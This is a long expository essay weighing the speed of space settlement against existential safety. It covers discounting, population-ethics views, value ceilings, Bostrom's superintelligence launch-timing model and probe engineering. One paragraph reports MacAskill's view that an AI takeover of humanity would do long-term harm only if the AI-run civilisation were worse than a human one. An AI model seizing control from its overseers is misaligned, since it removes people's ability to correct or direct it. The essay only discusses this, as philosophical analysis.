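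Suppose that some step on the way to settlement carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, that preparation halves this chance every 50 years, and that background risk is 0.1% a year. The best time to take the step is then after about 79 years, which raises the overall chance of success from 80% to about 86%. After that, another year of preparation would remove less risk than waiting would add. If preparation took 200 years to halve the step risk, it would be better not to wait.

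### When hurrying brings the end closer

Bringing progress forward also changes what humanity has time to achieve before its future ends. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents that future as a curve. Its height is the value humanity produces per year at a given time, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. An advancement of one year moves the entire curve one year to the left, so people reach each stage a year early.

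If something outside human control fixes the end date, humanity skips a year at today's level and gains an extra year at the final level:

gain ≈ (final yearly value − present yearly value) × years advanced

If the end date moves forward too, humanity skips the year at today's level and gets nothing to replace it:

gain ≈ −(present yearly value) × years advanced

Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value a year now and will produce 1,000 a year just before it ends. Advancing progress by one year gains 999 units if the end date stays the same, but loses 1 unit if the end also comes a year earlier.

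Ord gives examples of both sorts of ending in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. The Sun would burn out, or an asteroid would hit, on the same date however quickly people progressed. A technology that inevitably led to extinction soon after its discovery would arrive earlier if all progress came earlier. Premature exhaustion of resources and slow institutional decay might also come sooner.

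Bostrom's figure of 10²⁹ lives gained for each second sooner that settlement begins assumes that the future ends at a fixed time. Ord notes that the advancement Bostrom had in mind brings forward the growth to full settlement but does not change when the stars burn out. If the settlers' own activities ended the future, and starting sooner brought that end forward by the same amount, there would be no gain.

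Even if the date of humanity's end is fixed, advancing progress does not become more valuable the longer the future is, whereas survival does. Ord finds that in a million-year future spent mostly at a high plateau, advancing progress by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near term. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve.

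A rough comparison of effort supports Bostrom's ranking. Ord suggests that advancing all progress by a year might take about a year's work by everyone alive. Tarsney assumes, as a deliberately low estimate, that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if it devoted all its resources to that aim for the whole period. One year of that work would contribute a thousandth of a percentage point. With p at 0.8 and no background risk, this would be worth a delay of about 69,000 years, while the same effort spent on speed would bring progress forward by one year.

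Ord does not claim that progress is bad. He thinks the natural threats that progress might reduce are small, and that progress has probably introduced larger ones. He agrees that advancing some kinds of progress and not others, such as defences before weapons, is a promising idea, but it supports only those particular kinds. If advancing everything turned out to be harmful, advancing only the remaining kinds would probably be even worse.

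Another reply favors speed as a means to safety. A contributor to the forum thread *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* points to *Existential Risk and Growth*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster economic growth can raise the yearly risk for a while yet lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Humanity would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and richer people would have reason to give up more consumption for safety. The argument is strongest for state risks and much weaker if the discoveries themselves are the danger.

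### If the danger never passes

A civilisation that dies out in a thousand years would not benefit from galaxies lasting billions of years. The philosopher David Thorstad developed this objection in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). He argues that reducing existential risk is less valuable if the risk is high, unless the high risk is temporary.

In his simplest model, every century has the same value and carries the same risk. At a risk of 20% a century, the expected number of centuries to come is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ..., which adds up to 4. Removing all of this century's risk raises the total to 5. At a risk of 1%, doing so raises the total from 99 to 100. At any constant level of risk, removing all of this century's risk is worth one extra century, and cutting that risk by a hundredth of its size is worth only one extra year.

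The values become enormous again if humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon become very low. Thorstad doubts that it is. Tarsney considers the idea plausible but speculative, and he questions whether settling space would end the danger. Settlement would protect people from asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change, but it would offer limited protection, if any, against nuclear war, engineered pathogens or artificial superintelligence, which arguably pose greater risks. New technologies could also add dangers nobody has imagined yet.

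Constant risk also weakens the case for putting safety above speed. At 0.1% a year, a settled civilisation would last a thousand years on average, so starting a year earlier would add about a thousandth to its expected value. In the effort comparison above, a year of work on safety would have to be 80 times as effective as Tarsney's low estimate to be worth as much as a year's advancement. He regards that estimate as almost certainly far too pessimistic, so safety might still be worth more, but Bostrom could no longer rely on the lifespan of galaxies to show that it is.

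The best answer to this objection is that nobody knows the long-run risk. Tarsney points out that a civilisation which has survived for a long time has probably faced a low yearly risk, so the average risk we should expect falls over time. Suppose the long-run risk is equally likely to be 0.1% a year or one in a million. The expected lifespan is then about 500,000 years, almost all of it from the low-risk case. Under these assumptions, with value produced at a constant rate once settlement begins, the percentage point from the worked example justifies about 11,000 years of delay instead of 12. A reasonable chance of a safe future therefore restores most of safety's advantage over speed, though not Bostrom's 10 million years.

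### Whether safety also beats ordinary good works

Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk should also come before every other kind of philanthropy. Tarsney tests this broader claim with a model in which the future grows more valuable through settlement but becomes harder to influence. The model does not include the option of starting settlement sooner, so it does not compare safety with speed.

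Tarsney imagines a philanthropist with $1 million to spend. Vitamin A supplements at about $3,000 per life saved would produce roughly 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, meaning years of life in full health. The alternative is to spend the money on reducing existential risk. With dp as the resulting rise in the probability that civilisation survives the next thousand years, the value of that alternative is

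dp × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(s × t)] × e^(−rt) dt

Time t is measured from the start of settlement, a thousand years from now. The variable vₑ is the yearly value of life on Earth, vₛ is the yearly value of life around each settled star, and n is the number of stars within the distance settlers have covered. Because settlers spread in all directions, n grows with the cube of time.

| Quantity | Tarsney's value |
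|---|---|
| dp, the gain in survival probability from $1 million | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| s, the speed of settlement | 10% of light speed |
| vₛ, modest version | 300 million people around each star |
| vₛ, ambitious version | 10²⁵ simulated people around each star |
| End of the calculation | 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out |
| r, the yearly rate of disruptions | varied |

The gain of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ comes from the low estimate of what humanity could do in a thousand years, scaled down to the share of human labour that $1 million buys.

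The last term, e^(−rt), is the probability that no disruption has yet made the original intervention irrelevant. Such a disruption could be a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the philanthropist helped to save, or the arrival of another civilisation that would have filled the space even if humanity had died out. The calculation treats later lives as equally important, but discounts later value because a disruption is more likely to have occurred by then.

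In the modest version, reducing existential risk is worth more than the supplements only if the rate of disruptions is below about 0.0135% a year, or one in 7,400. Starting settlement 500 years later barely changes this threshold. The value of reducing existential risk falls with roughly the fourth power of the disruption rate, so at 0.1% a year, reducing the risk would be worth only about one three-thousandth as much as the supplements.

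In the ambitious version, at the same 0.1%, the intervention would be worth about a trillion times as much as the supplements. Even someone who gave this version one chance in a billion would value the intervention about a thousand times as much. Tarsney reports that an anonymous reviewer thought the probability of Dyson spheres and settlement at over 80% of light speed might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considers this overconfident but accepts that the available evidence does not settle the question.

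He concludes that the case for reducing existential risk seems robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that under some plausible assumptions it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Bostrom's "priority number one, two, three and four" therefore holds only if the rate of disruptions is low or we are willing to base the decision on such remote possibilities.

### If somebody else would settle instead

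Human extinction might not leave the stars unused forever. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, it is more than 50% likely that another species would rebuild civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

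If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that no other civilisation would replace ours. If the replacements were as good as human civilisation, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75% less than it first appears, which is the reduction MacAskill suggests. Their later start would add little to the case for preventing extinction, because by Ord's figures a species that began settling space 100 million years from now could still reach about 98% of the galaxies reachable today.

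Even after this reduction, safety keeps a large advantage over speed. Without background risk, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point in the worked example would still justify a delay of up to about 17 million years. MacAskill's probabilities are also personal estimates. If evolving technological intelligence is one of the "hard steps" that Hanson and colleagues describe, another mammal is less likely to do so in the time remaining.

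Bostrom's definition of existential risk partly allows for humanity being replaced. It refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, so the loss of humanity would not permanently destroy the potential of that life if another species on Earth later realised it. If an alien civilisation used the resources instead, they would not go to waste, but Earth-originating life would still have lost its potential.

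MacAskill's objection matters more if the replacements might be better than humans. With a 75% chance of replacement, human extinction would not be a loss in expectation if the replacement civilisation were at least a third more valuable than ours. Someone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the distant future therefore has to judge how other civilisations would compare with a human one, because believing that a civilisation is better than an empty universe is not enough.

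The same question arises if artificial intelligence takes control from humanity. MacAskill thinks that the AI systems would probably build a growing civilisation, so a takeover would do long-term harm only if that civilisation were worse than one under human control. He suspects that most readers would expect it to be worse. But he sees no strong reason to make that judgement while refusing to judge whether some human-led futures would be better than others.

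## Value questions that decide whether unused resources are wasted

Weighing speed against safety makes sense only if leaving a galaxy empty is a loss. That depends on moral assumptions, and changing one of them can make the loss smaller, eliminate it, or make each year of delay a gain.

### Whether lives add up

Bostrom's estimate holds for theories of value that are aggregative and do not discount the future, but he thinks a theory can fall somewhat short of both conditions. On aggregation, he considers a view in which diversity is part of the good, and a growing population might add to diversity more and more slowly. The loss is still enormous as long as some other significant part of the good keeps growing in proportion to population. Suppose that only a thousandth of the value of each extra life adds up, and the rest becomes negligible in a large population. His biological estimate of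 ten trillion lives a second then falls to the equivalent of ten billion lives a second, which is still more than the number of people alive today.

Critical-level views can reduce the loss much further. On these views a life adds value only to the extent that its well-being exceeds some positive threshold, and a life below the threshold subtracts value. If future lives averaged 10 on some scale of well-being, a threshold of 4 would remove 40% of the waste and a threshold of 10 would remove all of it. With a threshold above 10, every year of delay would prevent harm. On such a view, Bostrom's assumption that settlers could provide the minimum for a decent life is therefore not enough to show that delay is a loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, give the example of a future full of happy but very short-lived beings, such as digital minds run for one task and then shut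 down. On a critical-level view that future could be worse than an empty one.

### What a small discount rate does

A constant discount rate reduces the value of a future good by the same percentage for every year until it arrives, and the reductions compound. At 0.1% a year, a life a million years from now counts for one part in 10⁴³⁴ of a life today, so the 10³⁸ simulated lives that the supercluster could support in a century would together count for far less than one life today.

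If future lives are discounted, nearby stars still matter because settlers could reach them sooner. For a rough calculation, suppose that settlement starts in a thousand years, ships travel at a tenth of light speed, and ten billion people live around each star from the moment ships arrive. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of the time since settlement began, while the weight given to each life shrinks exponentially. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, most of the discounted value comes from the first several thousand years of settlement, when people are still within several hundred light years of Earth.

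| Yearly discount rate | Loss from one year's delay, in present-day lives | Delay worth accepting to raise the chance of success from 80% to 81% |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole supercluster) | about 3 × 10²⁰ | 69 million years |
| 0.1% | about 4 trillion | 12 years |
| 1% | about 460,000 | 15 months |
| 3% | about 0.00003 | 5 months |

The last column does not include background risk. A discount rate has the same effect on the break-even delay as a yearly chance of catastrophe, so the two would add together.

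Bostrom says that some discounting would not change his conclusion. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, he is right about the size of the loss, since four trillion lives a year is several hundred times the world's population. But the very long delays he was willing to accept are not worthwhile at that rate. Waiting ten million years to gain one percentage point of safety is worthwhile only if the rate is below about one part in a billion a year.

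A discount rate that falls over time reduces the value of distant future lives less than a constant rate does. If a life t years away counts for 1/(1 + 0.03t) of a life today, the rate starts at 3% a year and then falls. A life a billion years away counts for one part in 30 million of a life today, so ten trillion lives a second at that distance still count for more than 300,000 lives a second today.

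Utilitarians commonly reject discounting moral goods merely because they come later. At 1% a year, one death today would outweigh almost 500 million deaths in 2,000 years' time, which is hard to defend to the people who would die. Bostrom admits in a footnote that utilitarians may have to compromise on this, because actions might affect infinitely many people and undiscounted totals would then be infinite and hard to compare, but he sets that possibility aside. In *The nutshell kings*, Ćirković (2022) goes further and claims that nobody seriously doubts the need for discounting in futures studies. Many utilitarians do doubt it, and a constant rate would remove nearly all of the loss he calculated twenty years earlier.

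### If only existing people count

On a person-affecting view, an empty galaxy is not in itself a waste. Bostrom considers a utilitarian whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. He notes that almost any action with a large effect on the future also changes which people are born, for example because different sperm fertilise different eggs. Such an action makes hardly any particular future person better or worse off, so on this view the effect on existing people is what matters.

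If no one alive today will live long enough to use the stars, extinction is bad mainly because it cuts existing lives short. Bostrom estimated that loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life. He considered this loss comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk is very important but does not take priority over everything else.

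However, he thinks it overconfident to put the chance that some living people will benefit below about 1%. Medicine might halt ageing within decades, and technological forecasts have a poor record. It is less clear how much one person would gain from enormous resources, since billionaires are not vastly happier than people of modest means. But advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, with no obvious point at which more stops helping. A 1% chance of a billion years of experience has an expected value of ten million years.

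Existing people who die before settlement gain nothing from it. This gives a person-affecting utilitarian a reason for speed that a total utilitarian does not have, and she must weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. About 170,000 people die each day, or two a second. She counts these deaths as the loss from delay, where Bostrom counts ten trillion missing lives a second. Her loss is far smaller, but it is a much larger share of everything at stake.

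Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this trade-off into a model. It covers the launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the settlement of space plays no part in it. The benefit he counts is medical. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, which is how long they would live if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

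(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting until a launch is safer. In Bostrom's fuller model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying. It is worth waiting until another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than that year's deaths would cost. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for a risk that falls by 10% a year:

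| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount, and life after launch is twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, but each extra year of life adds less than the one before | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

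Discounting lengthens the wait here, although it shortened the acceptable delay in the settlement calculation. It removes most of the value of the centuries of extra life that a launch might bring, but barely reduces the weight of the risk of dying soon. The effect reverses when life after the launch would be much better, because an impatient person then wants the improvement sooner.

A total utilitarian would wait much longer given the same numbers. With an initial risk of 20%, people in the simplest version of Bostrom's model launch after eight months, when the risk is still about 19%. If the goal were instead to maximise the chance of a long future, and background risk were 0.1% a year, it would be best to wait about 29 years, when the remaining risk would be just under 1%. Without any background risk, the only loss from waiting would be the galaxies that recede out of reach, and the best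 wait would be about 176 years.

The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It gives everyone the same constant chance of dying, which is 2.5% a year for a life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. With the actual death rate, the eight-month wait would lengthen to several years.

Bostrom also finds that if safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, in many cases it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch. If a life is complete at about seventy, a later launch is better, because the young would have more to lose than the old would have to gain.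 Bostrom rejects that idea, arguing that extra years seem worth little now because old age usually brings illness and loss.

Bostrom says that his analysis, which considers only existing people, does not by itself support any policy. He had planned to cover the impersonal perspective as well, in which possible future generations count, but left it for later work. If possible future people count at all, results for existing people alone cannot determine when to launch AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

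### Whether value has a ceiling

Delay would also waste very little if a modest future were already about as good as a future can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "Common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another paper from Forethought, discusses whether value might have an upper bound near this point. On the simplest such view,

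V = f(total well-being)

where f always rises with well-being but never passes a ceiling. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is one such function. If its scale put Common-sense utopia at 90% of the ceiling, a future with twice the well-being would reach 99.4%, and one with four times the well-being 99.998%. Filling the supercluster could then add at most a tenth to the value of the future.

Many people would find a ceiling on value plausible, since few would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A ceiling also blocks arguments that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else.

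Oddly, if there is a ceiling on the total value of happy lives, the value of an extra one would depend on how many there have been anywhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. If the universe already contains a great many, anything people do makes only a small difference to the total. Over that small range, value rises almost in proportion to the number of lives added, so someone who believes in a ceiling might make nearly the same choices as someone who does not.

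*Beyond Existential Risk* raises the stronger objection that badness does not seem to have a matching lower limit. In "Common-sense Infernotopia", all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings living long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose a technology had a probability p of painlessly ending civilisation before this future began, and would otherwise make this world ten times as large. It is plausible that the technology should be used only if p is more than about 90%, leaving less than a 10% chance of the larger hell. This implies that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad.

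(The paper states the condition as p below 0.1, but its conclusion requires the chance of the larger hell, 1 − p, to be below 0.1.)

About 10²² star systems are within reach. If a good future can be worth at most about as much as one utopian solar system, while a bad one can be as bad as 10²² hellish ones, then the expected value of survival is negative whenever the chance of the worst outcome exceeds one in 10²². If that chance were one in a million, the expected harm would be 10¹⁶ times the greatest possible good. On these assumptions, it would be better to delay using cosmic resources, and extinction might be better still.

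*Beyond Existential Risk* presents this result as a reason to doubt that value is bounded, and it does count against views that set an upper limit on value but no lower limit. Adding a lower limit would avoid the result, but it would also imply that beyond some point, adding more tortured beings makes almost no difference. That seems harder to accept than the same claim about happy beings. But having only an upper limit brings back the problem of tiny probabilities that the limit was supposed to solve.

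### Suffering and the untouched cosmos

People with suffering-focused views object to expansion without assuming any ceiling. They give special priority to preventing suffering, and some negative utilitarians hold that nothing else matters. A larger civilisation would contain more minds, some of which would suffer. Suppose that 1% of the lives in settled space were as miserable as the others were good. On Bostrom's biological estimate, each second of delay would then prevent a hundred billion miserable lives as well as the good ones. Settlement would be bad on balance for anyone who gave a miserable life more than 99 times the weight of a good one.

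People who want to reduce future suffering would gain little from delay alone. If settlement happens eventually, waiting a year prevents only about one part in 5.5 billion of the suffering, for the same reason that it wastes so little happiness. They would gain much more by making a cruel future less likely or by preventing settlement altogether.

Ćirković replies that the suffering-focused arguments of Torres, Brian Tomasik and Marko Kovic depend on negative utilitarianism, a minority position that others need not accept. He is right about arguments that count only suffering. But a total utilitarian also subtracts suffering from happiness, and would oppose expansion if it seemed likely to produce more misery than joy. The Infernotopia argument does not require negative utilitarianism either. So the disagreement depends largely on predictions about how settlers would treat the beings they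 create.

Some people would prefer to leave most of space alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that on some environmentalist or suffering-focused views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as "an eternal nature preserve". A suffering-focused person might accept settlement by beings who could not suffer, but someone who thinks an untouched planet or star has value of its own would still regard settlement as damage.

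If an untouched star is valuable in itself, its light is not wasted when nobody collects it. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies beyond the reach of anyone on Earth, and on this preservationist view that protects them. Total utilitarians deny that something can be good when it benefits nobody. They would say that a barren rock has no interests and that replacing it with a planet of flourishing lives harms no one. Preservationists can answer that destroying something irreplaceable can be wrong even if no one suffers, as many people believe about wilderness or works of art.

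### Whether expansion makes civilisation safer

Some critics accept that a full universe could be good but think that trying to fill it would be dangerous. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that settlers would grow apart in biology, culture and values. Messages between them would take years or centuries, so no common government could keep the peace, and each group would have reason to attack before a rival did. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that ballistic missiles, which travel through space, made nuclear war faster, and warns that technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. He expects colonies in the solar system to become Earth's rivals and wants humanity to hold back from colonisation and concentrate on arms control and protecting the planet.

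Ćirković rejects the most extreme version of this fear, Torres's idea of civilisations with weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. He replies that no realistic actor could build such a weapon, even if the laws of physics barely allow it. He points out that people already have weapons that could ruin their only planet, and that this threat will continue for as long as they live on just one. He also thinks it arrogant to judge the conduct of people far in the future by present-day politics.

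Ćirković's reply on galaxy-destroying weapons is convincing, but Torres's argument does not depend on such weapons. Ćirković concedes that smaller weapons could be used in interplanetary or interstellar wars, and those might be enough to make expansion more dangerous than staying put. Living on several planets offers little protection against an enemy that can reach them all.

According to Ćirković, most sceptics ask only for delay. He asks how long it should last, since Earth will always have some unsolved problems. He compares the request to postponing action on climate change in the hope that later generations will find it cheaper, and calls leaving the work to them cowardly. The comparison assumes that settlement reduces the risk of extinction, which Deudney and Torres dispute. The best length of delay depends on how quickly preparation lowers the risk and how much risk each year of waiting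 adds. Nobody has reliable numbers for either, so Ćirković can fairly object to sceptics who never say what would end the delay.

He also complains that critics often attack plans to settle Mars as though those plans covered every kind of settlement. People could instead live in artificial habitats or hollowed-out asteroids. This answers the objection that Mars is a bad place to live, but colonies of any kind could still go to war.

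### Whether the resources are ours to use

Bostrom (2024), in the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that the preferences of others may matter as well as human values. The "cosmic host" is his term for whatever entities have the dominant influence at the largest scale of existence. They might be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation that contains us, or a god. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because an infinite or extremely large universe would contain many advanced civilisations.

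Members of the host might share norms, in the way that countries share the Geneva Conventions. They might have arrived at similar values as they matured, or each might follow rules that it expects the others to follow. Bostrom gives several reasons why humans should respect such norms:

- The host's members might treat us better or worse depending on how we act.
- Cosmic norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is.
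- Even if they are not, we may owe others some deference. A passenger who shares a sleeping compartment may have reason to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open.
- If moral truths are independent of what anyone wants, much older and more intelligent beings are more likely to have found them.

Such norms could change what counts as waste. Under them, a civilisation might be free to use part of the resources it controls for its own purposes but be expected to use the rest in some other way. Rushing to convert every star into happy lives could then violate the norms, and so could refusing to use the stars.

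Bostrom suggests that people might keep open the option of using resources until they can learn what the host thinks or approach its level of understanding. This would be a reason to delay using resources, but not necessarily to delay claiming them, because galaxies that recede out of reach can no longer be used. He adds that the norms might require something of us now, especially if later generations might be unwilling to follow them.

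The argument is weakest where it moves from the existence of advanced civilisations to the existence of norms that people on Earth could discover. Bostrom allows that the host's members might be in conflict or have nothing to do with each other, and so may have no common norms. Until the norms are known, they give a reason for caution about irreversible choices but cannot show whether an unused star is wasted.

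### Verdicts on delay

| View | Verdict on delay | Unsettled question |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, no discounting | A vast loss, but a minute share of the whole | Can a life that never begins be a loss? |
| Constant discounting | A larger share of a much smaller whole | Does a life matter less because it comes later? |
| Critical-level view | A smaller loss, or a gain if lives fall below the threshold | How good must a life be to improve the world? |
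| Person-affecting, no living person reaches the stars | No loss from empty galaxies | Do people owe anything to those who might never exist? |
| Person-affecting, living people might benefit | A loss for everyone who dies waiting, to weigh against safety | Will anyone alive now survive long enough? |
| Value with a ceiling and a floor | Almost no loss once one excellent society exists | Where is the ceiling? |
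| Value with a ceiling but no floor | Probably a gain | Can badness grow without limit? |
| Suffering-focused views | A small gain, and preventing a cruel expansion matters far more | How much happiness, if any, can make up for misery? |
| Untouched space has value of its own | A gain for as long as it lasts | Can something be good if it benefits nobody? |
| Deudney and Torres | A gain in safety | Does spreading out reduce conflict or create it? |
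| Ćirković | A longer period of danger on one planet | Which threats would settlement actually remove? |
| Cosmic host | Depends on the norms | Do such norms exist, and can people discover them? |

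## How fast the solar system and distant galaxies could be claimed

Any judgement about how much delay matters assumes that people, or their machines, could reach the stars and use them. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a single solar system could send probes to every reachable galaxy. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi question of why we see no sign of other civilisations, since if humans could do this with few resources, older civilisations could have done it long ago. They calculated that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could already have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies.

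In their plan, machines mine Mercury and turn it into solar collectors, which power a launcher that fires small self-copying probes. The probes repeat the process where they land. Building the collectors takes decades, powering the launch takes hours, and the longest flights take billions of years.

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that known physics allows and that later engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task. An acorn is already a solar-powered machine that builds a large structure to make more acorns, so they expect self-copying machines within the next few thousand years. Nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable starts when such machines exist, and they do not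 try to predict the date.

### Turning Mercury into solar collectors

A Dyson swarm is a huge number of separate collectors in orbit that catch most of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts of output. Mercury contains enough metal and rock to build one. Taking the planet apart against its own gravity requires about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much in about 80 minutes, but at the start there are hardly any collectors to catch it.

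Armstrong and Sandberg therefore begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and let the project pay for its own growth. They assume that:

- a third of the sunlight striking the collectors becomes usable power at the mine;
- a tenth of that power lifts material into space, and the rest goes on processing and waste;
- half of the material is suitable for collectors;
- turning rock into a working collector in orbit takes five years.

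Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules. On these figures, the first square kilometre of panels could lift enough rock in five years to make several hundred square kilometres of mirrors, which would power a much larger second round. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

Because the growth compounds, starting with ten times as many panels would save less than five years. The processing time matters more, since it sets the length of each round. The growth itself is the weak point, because in the model only power limits the speed of mining. Mining machines and factories would also have to multiply by many trillions, and the model leaves out the time and material needed to build them. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention the problem of cooling the planet's hot core as mining exposes it.

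### Small probes and the problem of stopping

The part of the probe that has to arrive and copy itself weighs 30 grams in the main design, including its computer and manipulator arms. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this by comparing it to seeds, some of which weigh a millionth of a gram. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, about 17 million times as much. It is based on a self-copying probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which would have needed 500 years to copy itself.

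The launcher stays at home, so the probe needs no fuel to set out, but it has to carry whatever it needs to stop. For a rocket, the mass at launch is

m₀ = m₁ × exp(artanh(v/c) / u)

Here m₁ is the mass that arrives, v/c is the probe's speed as a fraction of light speed, and u measures how much push the fuel gives, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. The function artanh rises without limit as v approaches c. For fission u is about 0.04, so stopping from half light speed takes about a million kilograms of rocket for every kilogram that arrives. From 99% of light speed, a fission rocket carrying 30 grams would have to weigh more than Jupiter. Better fuels allow higher speeds:

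| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Launch mass of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Galaxies in reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Energy for the whole fleet (joules) | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 9.1 × 10²⁸ |
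| Time to power the launch, 30 g payload | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
| Time to power the launch, 500-tonne payload | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

The version without a rocket works only for very distant galaxies. The expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe, so after a long enough journey it arrives with little speed left. A magnetic sail, which would brake against a galaxy's magnetic field, might also replace the rocket, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave it out to keep their estimate conservative.

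Their totals are well below Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies because they count only bright galaxies and assume that probes coast. A probe that coasts after launching at half light speed gets about 4 billion comoving light years from home, roughly half as far as a ship that keeps accelerating back to that speed.

Dust could destroy some probes on the way, so spares would have to be sent. At 99% of light speed, a speck of 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that a probe can survive anything smaller, and that it folds up to a cross-section of one square centimetre while coasting. They calculate that about 31 probes would then have to set out for one to reach the farthest galaxies, and round this up to 40.

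### What the six hours refer to

The six hours in the title are the time a finished Dyson swarm would need to power the fusion fleet, the most demanding of the four. They exclude the 31 years of mining and all of the travel. They allow for losses. The swarm turns a third of the sunlight into power and the launcher passes on half of that, so the probes receive about one hour's worth of the Sun's output.

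MacAskill's figure in *Persistent Path-Dependence* is minutes or hours of solar output, which matches the table's range for 30-gram payloads. With one-tonne payloads, the fission fleet would take almost two years of solar output, which is still very short compared with the journey.

The launch would probably take much longer than the energy figures imply. Launching the fission fleet in half an hour would mean firing about 130,000 probes a second. Armstrong and Sandberg mention magnetic guns, lasers and particle beams as possible launchers but do not design one in detail. Even at a million times Earth's gravity, a probe would have to accelerate over about 1.4 million kilometres to reach half light speed, nearly four times the distance to the Moon. These limits would matter little to a civilisation that could spread the launches over centuries, and Armstrong and Sandberg think settlers would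 be more likely to use spare energy over a long time than to divert the Sun's whole output.

They consider the rocket efficiencies and the dust estimate the most vulnerable parts of the design. Their fission engine extracts 90% of the theoretically available energy, while they estimate that current reactor designs extract just over 50%. At 50%, each fission probe would weigh about 3,500 tonnes, and powering the launch would take two days. That is a hundredfold increase, but the conclusion still holds.

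Dust is a bigger threat. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that if there were ten times as much large-grained dust, it would be problematic to reach anything beyond the Local Group. By their own formula, though, forty probes per target, travelling at 99% of the speed of light, would still be enough out to about 1.4 billion light years, but the farthest galaxies would need hundreds of trillions of probes each.

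### Arrival and copying

A probe that reaches a galaxy would land on an asteroid or planet, copy itself, build a new swarm around the local star, and launch slower probes at the other stars. Nearly every star in reach would have a colony after two or three generations of copying. Each generation adds only decades of building, so travel takes up most of the time. At half light speed, the trip to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, takes about 5 million years.

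The dust inside the Milky Way may be too thick for launching directly from the Sun. In that case, the first probes would build launch sites roughly ten thousand light years outside the galaxy. This would add tens of thousands of years, a small delay for journeys that can take billions. It is much less certain that the machinery would still work on arrival. Some probes would have to start up again after coasting for billions of years, and Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that there may be a basic limit on how long machines can last.

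### Why the solar system comes first

Launching one 35-tonne fission probe would take about as much energy, including launcher losses, as humanity now uses in a year and a half. A finished swarm of collectors around the Sun could supply that much in less than ten microseconds. A group that wants to claim distant galaxies would therefore do better to build collectors first. If it spent its resources on one early starship, rivals that built collectors would soon launch millions.

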